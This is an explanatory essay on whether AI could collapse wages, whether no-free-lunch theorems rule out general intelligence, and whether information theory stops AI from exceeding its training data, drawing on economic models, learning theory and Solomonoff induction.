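Smith takes the comparison with horses seriously. He thinks that cities got rid of horses mainly because stables took up valuable land and the animals took up people's time, and that people could face a similar problem with energy if owners of AI bid up its price until others could not afford fuel or food. He doubts that this will happen, partly because energy isn't the main obstacle to making more compute. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. In the 2026 version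 he describes his post as a case for laws that limit how much land and energy data centres can take, so his argument then depends more on passing such laws than on Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage.

People do differ from horses in ways that matter here. Owners decided whether a horse was worth keeping, while people own land and shares, can retrain, and in many countries vote.

### When technology must raise wages

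Caselli and Manning (2019) concluded in *Robot arithmetic* that new technology is unlikely to reduce everyone's wages. They also showed that it raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines, get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they appear to have done in the data.

An earlier version, *Robot Arithmetic* (2017), contains a short proof for an economy with one good and one kind of worker. It assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, that firms compete perfectly and that the interest rate *i* stays constant. Leaving out materials, total wages are whatever remains of output after the owners of machines have taken their return:

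*wL* = *F*(*L*, *K*, *θ*) − (*i* + *δ*)*K*

Here *L* is the number of workers, *K* the stock of machines, *θ* the level of technology and *δ* the rate at which machines wear out. Better technology raises output *F*. It may also lead firms to buy more machines, but the last machine they buy adds just enough output to pay for itself, so that effect cancels out. Total wages rise by the whole of the direct gain:

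*L* × d*w*/d*θ* = ∂*F*/∂*θ* > 0

Firms can always build more machines, and competition limits the machines' owners to the going rate of return. Workers are the only input that nobody can produce more of, so the gain goes to them. If there are several kinds of worker, at least one kind must gain, but others can lose unless people can change occupations freely.

The proof depends on labour being in fixed supply, which would no longer be true if an AI could do everything a worker does. Caselli and Manning acknowledge this. In their model, if firms could build robots identical to people, wages would fall to zero, as would all prices. They describe this as an economy of total abundance and say their method isn't suited to studying how it would come about. They also point out that if robots needed some rare mineral, its owners might collect the gains instead of workers.

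### Wages after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies the case that Caselli and Manning set aside. He assumes that computers can do every kind of valuable work, each for some finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. Energy production is probably an example, while hospitality may not be. In his model AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, and people may keep some of the rest to themselves. If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is:

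*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

*Q* is the economy's total compute, and *H* is the compute needed to replicate everyone's work when each person does the task hardest to replicate. *A* is the output from one unit of compute. A worker earns *A* times the compute needed to replace them, which is the same ceiling as *r*/10 in Albrecht's example.

Labour's share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), which shrinks towards zero as compute grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. With ten billion workers, *H* is at most 10²⁸, and labour's share would be about one part in 10²⁶.

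A tiny share of an enormous total can still be a good income. Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it, if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and went back to producing as people did before, they would make what they used to earn. If they now earned less than that, the move would raise total output, but a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they cannot be earning less. This result concerns total wages, and Restrepo shows that a particular group's pay can drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that only they could do.

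The proof fails if the zone needs land or energy, because its residents would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of both. He also shows that wages and land income combined would still rise, though this would mainly benefit people who own land.

In Barnett (2025), *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by Epoch AI, land is the centre of the argument. Barnett uses a standard formula for output:

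*Y* = *A* × *Lᵃ* × *Kᵇ* × *Wᶜ*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

*L* now includes AI workers as well as people, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. If labour and capital both grow *n*-fold while land stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of *n*⁻ᶜ. If *c* is 0.1 and AI helps expand labour and capital a thousandfold, wages would halve unless technology also doubled what the same inputs produce. The decline is fairly slow, but it would be steeper if land were harder to replace than this formula assumes.

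Barnett thinks faster innovation may well keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives, but he doesn't think it can do so forever, because even 1 per cent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years. In an economy of humans alone, wages stop falling at subsistence because workers who earn less than that die. With AI workers, the floor is the cost of powering an AI, which could be lower than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

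These odds concern wages, but people can have other income. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect most people to become much better off even as their wages collapse, partly because of income from investments. Anyone without investments would depend on the state or on charity.

### Demand for human services

The ceiling on wages holds only if customers don't care who does the work. If they will pay extra for a human carer or musician, people in those jobs can earn more than it would cost to replace them.

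Economic Forces reports some evidence that customers will still want work done by people. In experiments that Alex Imas cites, making a human-made artwork exclusive to one buyer raised its value by 44 per cent, against 21 per cent for an AI-generated one. Economic Forces also cites research on why spending moves from food to manufactured goods to services as countries develop. Rising incomes explain more than three quarters of the shift, and changing prices explain the rest. But until recently people provided most of those services, so we cannot tell from these figures whether customers wanted the service or the person.

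Philip Trammell, whose objections Albrecht takes seriously, expects AI to keep inventing new products that compete with human services for people's money and time. Original Coca-Cola's share of the soda market fell from half to below 20 per cent as other drinks multiplied, even though many people still liked it. Restrepo doubts that the human touch is beyond AI. He asks whether patients would still insist on a human therapist if an AI system combined the skills of the best therapists and was available at any hour.

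Albrecht offers a lower bound on labour's share of income. Suppose AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy, and people still do 30 per cent of the work behind the remaining spending. Labour's share would then be at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent. The multiplication is correct, but both inputs are assumptions. If labour's share fell from the 56 per cent in his reply to Citrini to 4.5 per cent, total output would have to grow more than twelvefold to keep total pay the same.

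A person may also be necessary for legal or practical reasons. In Garicano's model, if every task needs some human work and compute is plentiful, all the income goes to labour. His example is radiology, where demand for radiologists and their wages have reached record highs since 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them. Image-reading systems still need somebody to handle unusual cases and take legal responsibility.

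### "Labour" and "capital"

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that economists often settle the question through their choice of terms, before they build a model. "Labour" means people and "capital" means the things they use, such as tractors. Tractors make farm workers more productive, so anyone who classifies AI as capital will tend to expect higher wages. But Byrnes uses AGI to mean a combination of chips, software, electricity and robots that, unlike a tractor, can start and run a company and learn whatever new skills it needs.

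Byrnes argues that AGI would combine a property of workers with a property of products. When a population grows, the extra people find new things to do, so work doesn't run out. When factories make more of a product, they usually learn to make it more cheaply. An AGI that did both would find uses for more AGI while its own cost kept falling. Byrnes concludes that the market would never settle at a stable price and that growth would lead to further growth.

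Several readers objected, some in defence of economists. They argued that a market can balance supply and demand today even if both will be different tomorrow, that economists have long studied this kind of growth, and that chips or electricity might run short. Some thought that economists don't expect AI this capable any time soon, which is a disagreement about technology rather than words. Readers also pointed out that Tyler Cowen treats AI as partly labour, partly capital and partly a rise in productivity. An economics professor sided with Byrnes and suggested dividing inputs into physical work and information processing instead.

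Byrnes's criticism applies fairly well to the proof in *Robot Arithmetic*, which assumes that robots are capital and that labour stays fixed, although Caselli and Manning say openly what happens otherwise. It doesn't apply to Restrepo, who measures people and machines in the same unit, the compute needed to do the work. The terms "labour" and "capital" can mislead people, but economists can do without them.

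Byrnes also objects that textbooks compare trade with isolation and leave out robbery. England and Portugal both gain from exchanging cloth for wine, but a country strong enough to seize the wine might gain more. In Ricardo's model, each side keeps what it owns and can refuse a deal. Restrepo's zone without AI likewise needs someone to stop outsiders from taking its land. Smith assumes throughout that humans own the AI and receive its profits, and he worries that this could end. Even lawful trade can leave people without necessities. He mentions a famine in India in the late 1800s that killed millions, and growing crops for sale is thought to have made it worse.

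### Employment in 2026

In *Why AI Advancements May Push Some Workers Out of the Labor Force*, Leukhina (2026) notes that unemployment has been rising in occupations where AI is more common, and attributes this to short-run uncertainty about a new technology. For the long run, she uses a simple model of comparative advantage to show how AI could lead some workers to leave the labour force, even though the same theory is supposed to guarantee people work.

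Studies of AI's effect on young workers have had mixed results. In *No Widespread Displacement...*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it detected no fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found that hiring of young people had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI is at least partly responsible.

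Such studies can show whether employers are hiring fewer beginners for particular jobs. They are much weaker evidence about wages after AGI, because today's systems cannot do every task and people who lose one kind of work can still move to another that AI does badly. They also cannot test Ricardo's theorem, which would be true whether or not those people found jobs that paid enough to live on.

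## No-free-lunch theorems and the claim that general intelligence cannot exist

The economic arguments above mostly allow that AI could one day match people at most kinds of work, but some researchers have argued on mathematical grounds that no intelligence, human or artificial, can be general. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally well on average over every possible problem, and no better than guessing.

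David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute published the best-known version for machine learning in 1996. Cullen Schaffer, crediting Wolpert, had presented a version in 1994 as a "conservation law for generalization performance", meaning that a learner's success on some problems is offset by failure on others. In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem about search, the task of finding the best of many options, such as the shortest route through a list of cities.

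### The proof by counting

Suppose an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range, and we learn that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) count the rules that fit these observations. Each of the other 16 numbers could become any of 19 values, so there are 19¹⁶ such rules. Fixing the value for 0 leaves 15 numbers free, so 19¹⁵ of the rules turn 0 into 0, another 19¹⁵ turn it into 1, and so on for every value up to 18. Any guess is therefore right for exactly one in 19 of the rules that fit.

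In general, if there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible outputs, and the learner has seen the outputs for *m* of the inputs, then *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit what it has seen. Of these, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ give any particular answer for a new input, so any guess is right under 1/*k* of them. This is also true for a cleverer learner, because it sees the same data, and so makes the same guess, whichever of these rules is true.

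Even the spread of good and bad results is the same for every learner. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) shows this with an example in which a learner predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 ways of making the predictions. Each way makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories and three errors in one history. Across the eight histories, a learner that expects tomorrow's oatmeal to be like today's therefore does no better than one that expects the opposite.

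Wolpert's theorem extends this to any two learning methods *A* and *B*. If we add up the expected errors over all possible rules *f*, counting only inputs that the learner has not seen, the totals are equal:

Σ E(error | *f*, *A*) = Σ E(error | *f*, *B*)

This holds when an answer is simply right or wrong, though it can fail for other ways of scoring errors.

### General and universal intelligence

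In July 2017, the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel drew on the theorem to argue that superintelligence could not exist, in an essay he has since updated on The Intrinsic Perspective. He imagines a superorganism that is fitter than every existing species in that species' own environment. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such a creature, but it could not exist, and Hoel thinks the same is true of superintelligence, because adapting a brain or a network to one task handicaps it at others. He says he does not want to rely on the proof itself, since it counts all possible problems regardless of how likely they are. He relies instead on a looser "No Free Lunch principle", drawn mainly from evolution.

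In a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, the AI researcher François Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that we know this "for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem. Yudkowsky quotes the passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

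The dispute became more public in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. His example was chess, which people play badly because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. By "general" he meant that a system could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks brains and large AI models come close to this. He was also impressed that people, who evolved to hunt and gather, had invented chess.

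LeCun answered in a paper he co-wrote, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). He and his colleagues deny confusing the two terms, because they think people have neither kind of intelligence. They argue that brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that people fail to notice this because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

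If "general" means able to learn any possible rule, Goldfeder and colleagues are right. An arbitrary rule for sorting images of just 60 pixels, each black or white, into two groups would need a table with 2⁶⁰ entries, more than a thousand for every synapse in a human brain. Hassabis avoids this difficulty by assuming "enough time and memory". But nobody has needed to learn such a table, and a system that could not learn it might still do everything people do.

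Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, draws a more careful conclusion from the same mathematics. He argues that a claim about AGI is undefined, rather than false, until someone specifies the tasks, their frequency, and the resources allowed. That demand is reasonable, and the phrase "most cognitive tasks that people do" partly meets it. He also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI. But if scores run from 0 to 1, moving 1 per cent of the mix onto tasks that the system fails lowers its average by at most 0.01, so such a change matters only to a system that barely qualified.

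### Problems that nobody meets

The theorem implies that AGI is impossible only if intelligence should be judged by average performance over all possible problems, with each counting equally. In the example with 19 numbers, counting every rule equally amounts to assuming that each value came from a separate roll of a 19-sided die. The values for 4, 8 and 11 then carry no information about the value for 0, so no learner does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, who called this the definition of "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

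Wolpert does not claim that we live in such a universe. His 1996 paper denied that all algorithms are equivalent in practice. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he wrote that "in no sense" should anyone read the theorems as advocating equal weights for all problems. He uses the equal weights as a tool for comparing algorithms. How well an algorithm does in practice depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it actually meets. (He means only that its assumptions fit those problems, and not that it shares human goals.)

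Real problems have structure that random data almost always lacks. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure this difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Random data almost never has a short program, since at most one string in 2ᵏ⁻¹ can be shortened by *k* bits. For 100 bits, that is fewer than one in 10²⁹. Yet Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including image datasets, far below the length that random labels would need.

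Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether each subject needs its own kind of learner. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks, rearranged them as images, and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The tables have no spatial structure for these networks to use, but the networks still learned patterns that held for new cases. GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complex ones, and even untrained networks of the same design did so to some extent. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that very different real problems share a good deal of structure, and that a flexible learner biased toward simplicity can handle many of them.

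The theorem applies to anything that turns data into conclusions by a fixed method. If human brains work that way, using the theorem to rule out general intelligence in machines would also rule it out in people. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the theorem does not cover reasoning too informal for any such method to capture, and someone could try to exempt people on those grounds. Goldfeder and colleagues instead accept that human intelligence is not general. But lacking generality in their sense has not stopped people from doing science, and it gives no reason to think that it would stop a machine. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, also points out that an AGI has to work in only one universe.

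Yudkowsky compares the human brain with those of other primates. People do better in an extremely broad set of environments, including many that natural selection never prepared them for. They can work on the Moon because it resembles the Earth at a deep enough level for past experience to remain useful. One of Hoel's readers made the same comparison with lizards.

One learner can be better than another at many things even if all averages are equal, because its losses can fall on problems that never come up. The example with 19 numbers has 19¹⁹ rules, or about 2 × 10²⁴. Suppose that only 1,000 of them ever occur, and that learner *A* gets everything right on those 1,000 while learner *B* gets everything wrong. To balance the totals, *B*'s average accuracy on the remaining rules needs to be only about 5 × 10⁻²² higher than *A*'s. The theorem therefore allows *A* to beat *B* on every problem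 that anyone meets.

The theorem about search needs an even more specific condition. Imagine an optimiser looking for the highest point on a map by checking one location after another. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all such methods do equally well over a set of equally likely maps only if shuffling the heights among the locations always produces another map in the set. Maps of real landscapes do not meet this condition, because shuffling the heights would put mountain peaks next to the sea floor. Few sets of maps meet the condition. With ten locations and two possible heights, there are 1,024 maps and about 10³⁰⁸ sets of maps, of which only 2,047 meet it. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), the theorem fails in all but a few extreme cases if locations can vary continuously.

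MIRI quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's reaction to Chollet's argument. Aaronson called the no-free-lunch theorem trivial and said that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign".

A different theorem might better support the claim that general intelligence cannot exist. The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* dismisses the existing theorems as uninteresting but asks whether a broader result could show that generalising is hard in realistic environments too. Such a result would have to use facts about those environments. Other researchers have since claimed to prove a related result, that learning human-like behaviour is intractable.

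### The argument from finite energy

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that uses its finite energy on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads it over infinitely many, because the energy available for each task approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. They present this as another way of framing the no-free-lunch theorem, but it is a separate argument, since the theorem would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy.

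Sharing 100 units of energy equally among *N* tasks does leave 100/*N* for each. But people perform a finite number of tasks, so a system that matched them would not need to divide its energy among infinitely many. Tasks also don't always need separate shares, since someone who learns arithmetic can use it in accounting, carpentry and physics. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several related tasks can improve performance, but can also harm it when the tasks compete for the same capacity.

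The no-free-lunch argument is stronger when it compares a specialist with a generalist on the same budget. Some proponents say that one AI should fold our proteins and a different one should fold our laundry, and they cite AlphaFold, a system built to predict the shapes of proteins. For a fixed amount of computing, a well-designed specialist should do at least as well at its own task as a generalist. However, *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, a forum post, points out that the gains from specialising eventually run out, since no system can get more than 100 per cent of arithmetic problems right. Developers can also increase the budget and combine many specialists into one system.

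Goldfeder and colleagues expect the protein specialist to beat a system asked to do both jobs, unless that system "internally recovers specialization". Some current models do something similar by sending different queries to different parts of the network. The exception is wide enough to include an AGI made of many specialised parts. An AGI could also use a chess program or AlphaFold as a tool, as people do.

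An AGI would not have to match the best specialist anyway, because the standard is human performance. The reader who mentioned lizards also compared Hoel's argument with the claim that no machine can be superhumanly fast because nothing can exceed the speed of light. Machines can move far faster than people while staying well below that limit. Similarly, there may be a point beyond which getting better at one task means getting worse at another, but people could be a long way from it.

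Hoel's evidence is now dated. He cited experiments in which no game-playing program did well across a full selection of computer games, and he described separate AI systems for flying planes and filtering spam. In a later note, he concedes that single agents now do very well at multiple tasks, and he expects human-equivalent general AI within his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

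### Inductive bias

The no-free-lunch theorems show that nobody can learn from data alone. A learner also needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others that fit the same data.

In the example with 19 numbers, one rule that fits leaves every number unchanged. Another calculates *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) and keeps the remainder after dividing by 19. Both give the right answers for 4, 8 and 11, but the second turns 0 into 9. Most of us find the first more plausible, though both fit the observations equally well.

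Textbooks advise choosing from a small family of rules, because a large family can fit almost any data by accident. There are 361 rules of the form *a*₁*x* + *a*₀, compared with 130,321 if we also allow *x*² and *x*³ terms. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the odd-looking rule also belongs to a family of only 361, those of the form *x*³ − 4*x*² + *a*₁*x* + *a*₀. A learner who chose that family would do well if the odd rule were true and badly if the plain one were. Learning theory explains why the family should be small, but not which small family to choose.

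Sterkenburg and Grünwald derive a weaker theorem that doesn't assume all problems are equally likely. It says that for any method that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly while another such method does well. They add that many standard methods also need a model, which the user must choose, and that these methods provably do about as well as the chosen model allows.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies when a learner tries to get its bias from experience, for example by preferring simple rules because they have worked before. If each past problem is an observation, and every sequence of problems is equally likely, then past problems provide no information about the next one.

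They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population applies a fixed rule to the 19 numbers, and survives a day only if its rule leaves that day's number unchanged. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every possible rule equally often, only one survivor in 19 passes when a new number comes up on the fourth day, the same fraction as on the first, so selection has not prepared the survivors for new tests. Real evolution presumably did not start with every rule equally common. Simple chemical machines form more readily than complicated ones, so life had a bias towards simple rules from the beginning.

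Some people dismiss Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem by saying that the world has structure. He replies that showing some problems are likelier than others isn't enough to determine which algorithm suits them. His favourite example is cross-validation, the common practice of setting aside part of the data, testing several methods on it and keeping the one that does best. He compares it with anti-cross-validation, which keeps the one that does worst. The two perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, and nobody has written down exactly what we must assume about the world to justify using cross-validation.

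This is a version of David Hume's problem of induction. We cannot use past success to justify relying on past success without arguing in a circle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has not justified his equal weights either. Whoever is right, the problem does not support the case against AGI. If past events were no evidence about future ones, we could not predict tomorrow's sunrise, and AI's past failures would be no evidence that it will fail in the future.

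### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a bias meant to suit any subject. His method treats every possible computer program as a predictor and gives a program of length ℓ bits a starting weight of 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrives, programs that predicted it well gain weight relative to those that did not.

Suppose there were only two programs, starting with equal weights. One always predicts a 1, and the other treats each digit as a coin flip. After five 1s in a row, the first program has given the data a probability of 1 and the second a probability of 1/32. The first therefore has 32 times the weight of the second, and together they give a probability of about 98 per cent to another 1.

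The full method comes with a guarantee that takes only a line to prove. Let *p*ᵢ(*x*) be the probability that program *i* gives to the data *x*, and let *w*ᵢ be its starting weight. The mixture of all programs gives the data a probability of:

*M*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ(*x*)

Since every term in the sum is zero or more, *M*(*x*) is at least *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ(*x*) for each program. Taking logarithms gives:

−log₂ *M*(*x*) ≤ −log₂ *p*ᵢ(*x*) + ℓᵢ

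A standard measure of prediction error, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened. If the best predictor is a program of 1,000 bits, the total error of Solomonoff's method is at most 1,000 bits higher than that program's, however long the data goes on. Over a million predictions, the difference averages at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because for most possible sequences, no short program predicts well, so doing nearly as well as the best one doesn't ensure accurate predictions.

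Nobody can run the method. A computer cannot work out in general whether a program will ever produce its next output, so no algorithm can calculate the mixture. Any predictor that a computer can run will also fail badly on some sequence that a rival predicts well, because a programmer can always write a rival that makes the opposite predictions.

The choice of programming language is another difficulty. A pattern that takes ten bits to describe in one language may take thousands in another. The difference fades over long enough data, but for data of any fixed length, someone could choose a language that favours whichever patterns they liked. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), regard Solomonoff induction as "witness to the possibility of general learning" that requires only some structure in the world. Ebtekar and colleagues name McGregor, Herrmann,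 Neth and Sterkenburg as critics of its standing as the ideal of induction. Wolpert objects that the method simply assumes a preference for short programs, which does not contradict his theorem.

Ebtekar and colleagues try to meet these objections by measuring how long a program must be when it can consult all the information that the learner already has, including its software and stored data. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for someone who knows where to find the play. They prove that a rival can do much better only if its code already contains information about the data that the learner lacks. This result is a good reason to use the method if one could, but they accept that it does not guarantee accurate predictions. They raise the same problem for Goldblum and colleagues, whose evidence that the world is simple comes from past data and so also relies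 on induction.

Solomonoff induction shows that a learner does not need a separate hand-made bias for each subject. Nobody can run it, so it does not show that anyone can build an AGI. Human beings are better evidence for that. Ebtekar and colleagues think current AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, though they call the evidence preliminary. In one experiment they cite, a neural network trained on the output of random programs learned to imitate it.

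### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. They define it as a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns something new. It need not be a single network, and they expect it to rely on specialised parts and models of how the world works.

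LeCun has expected for some time that machines will surpass people. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum discussion, quotes his prediction that they will one day do so "in all domains where humans are intelligent". This is more demanding than AGI in the usual sense, which only has to match people. Some readers of the discussion were puzzled that he could predict this and still deny that AGI is possible.

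Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions of AGI that claim true generality, such as success at everything computable. Hassabis has defined AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task people can do, which they call inconsistent rather than infeasible because it uses the word "general" for a limited set of tasks. They say the wording matters because it sets the goal of an entire field, which may be true, but renaming a system does not make it less capable.

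Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence could do everything that people worry advanced AI could do. If a system can learn to exceed people at any task, it can learn to exceed them at breaking into computers, persuading voters and designing better AI. Having to learn these skills first would cause some delay, but by this definition a system is better the faster it learns. A group of specialized systems working together could also be as hard to control as one general system. LeCun has a separate reason to doubt the danger, which is that an intelligent system need not want to dominate anyone. The no-free-lunch theorems have no bearing on that claim, because it concerns what AI systems will want.

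## Information theory and the claim that AI cannot exceed its training data

Even a learner with a good inductive bias has to get its knowledge from somewhere. Language models get most of theirs from text that people wrote, so it can seem obvious that they will never know more than people do. A theorem from information theory, the mathematics of measuring and transmitting messages, appears to prove this, though the intuition is much older.

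### From Lovelace to Samuel

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She warned readers not to exaggerate the engine's powers, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to perform. *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints the note.

Turing (1950) treated this as an objection to thinking machines. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's remark did not rule out machines that learn. He replied to people who said that a machine can never do anything really new that nobody can be certain their own original work did not simply grow from what they were taught. He also suspected them of assuming that whoever learns a fact sees all its consequences at once, a mistake he thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone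 to. If that were so, working out the consequences would have no value.

In 1952 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He thought it could, if it tried variations at random and kept the ones that worked, much as natural selection does.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, May 1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener complained that people dismissed the dangers of machines because they believed nothing could come out of a machine that nobody had put into it. His counterexample was checkers, where learning programs could clearly beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

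Arthur Samuel, who had written such a program at IBM, disagreed with Wiener in the same journal that September. In a passage that Today in Science History quotes, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the odd malfunction. His program had started beating him quite early on, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*. This is consistent with his remark, because he had put in the rules of checkers and a procedure for learning from games, and the program used them to become a better player than he was. The remark is true of the program's instructions, and Samuel used it to argue that machines have no will of their own, but it doesn't limit how well they can play.

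### The data processing inequality

Information theory makes "what has been put in" precise. The entropy of an uncertain outcome, written *H*, is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine it. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, a million flips have a million bits, and a certain outcome has none. The mutual information between two things, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other.

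Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply these ideas to training. Let *X* be whatever we want the model to learn about, *D* the training data and *Z* the trained model. If the model has no access to *X* except through *D*, then:

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*)

This is the data processing inequality. To prove it, we write the information that *D* and *Z* together give about *X* in two ways:

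*I*(*X*; *D*, *Z*) = *I*(*X*; *D*) + *I*(*X*; *Z* | *D*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *D* | *Z*)

The bar in *I*(*X*; *Z* | *D*) means "for someone who already knows". Someone who has the data learns nothing more about *X* from the model, so this term is zero. Therefore, *I*(*X*; *Z*) equals *I*(*X*; *D*) minus a quantity that cannot be negative.

Suppose a witness sees a coin land and reports the result correctly 90 per cent of the time. The report carries about 0.53 bits about the coin. If a second person passes the report on, also with 90 per cent accuracy, the second message is correct 82 per cent of the time and carries 0.32 bits. A listener cannot recover the lost 0.21 bits by processing the second message.

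### Holloway's argument

In 2023 Eric Holloway, in *Can AI Create its Own Information?*, used a related theorem to argue that AI can never take over from human creativity. He treats training as a function *T* that turns a dataset *D* into a model, and generation as a function *G* that turns the model into new data. Applying a function to something never increases its entropy, so:

*H*(*G*(*T*(*D*))) ≤ *H*(*T*(*D*)) ≤ *H*(*D*)

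Holloway concludes that AI never creates new information, whatever the dataset or algorithm, and will always depend on human creators. He calls the singularity, the idea that AI will one day replace human creativity, a "mathematically refuted religion".

The first, minor fault is that the theorem holds only for functions that always give the same output for the same input, while training and generation normally use random numbers. A program that prints a thousand coin flips needs no data, yet its output has a thousand bits of entropy. Holloway could fix this step with the data processing inequality, which also covers random processing, because coin flips carry no information about the world. He also describes the entropy as ever-decreasing, though the "≤" signs mean it can also stay the same.

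The more serious fault is the premise that entropy measures what a creator contributes. A well-shuffled pack of cards has about 226 bits of entropy and a sorted pack has none, yet the queen of hearts is far easier to find in the sorted pack. A chess player who picks at random among 30 legal moves produces almost five bits of entropy per move, while a perfect player in a position with a single best move produces none. If a machine turned a million mediocre games into flawless play, entropy would fall at every step, as Holloway's formula requires.

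The argument also proves too much. A mathematician who derives a theorem from axioms applies rules to something already known, so by this measure the theorem contains no new information either. Holloway could answer that human minds do not work by applying functions to data, but his conclusion would then depend on that separate claim about minds rather than on the entropy theorem.

Finally, *D* in Holloway's formula is a fixed dataset, but an agent that runs a program, searches the web or operates a laboratory instrument receives data that was not in its training data.

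### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a good test of whether AI can exceed its training data, because that data contained no human games. It received the rules of chess and a learning procedure, played against itself, and became far stronger than any person. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules and the procedure are simple to describe, while the trained network holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Standard theories of information appear to imply that AlphaZero learned little or nothing, a conclusion the paper considers mistaken.

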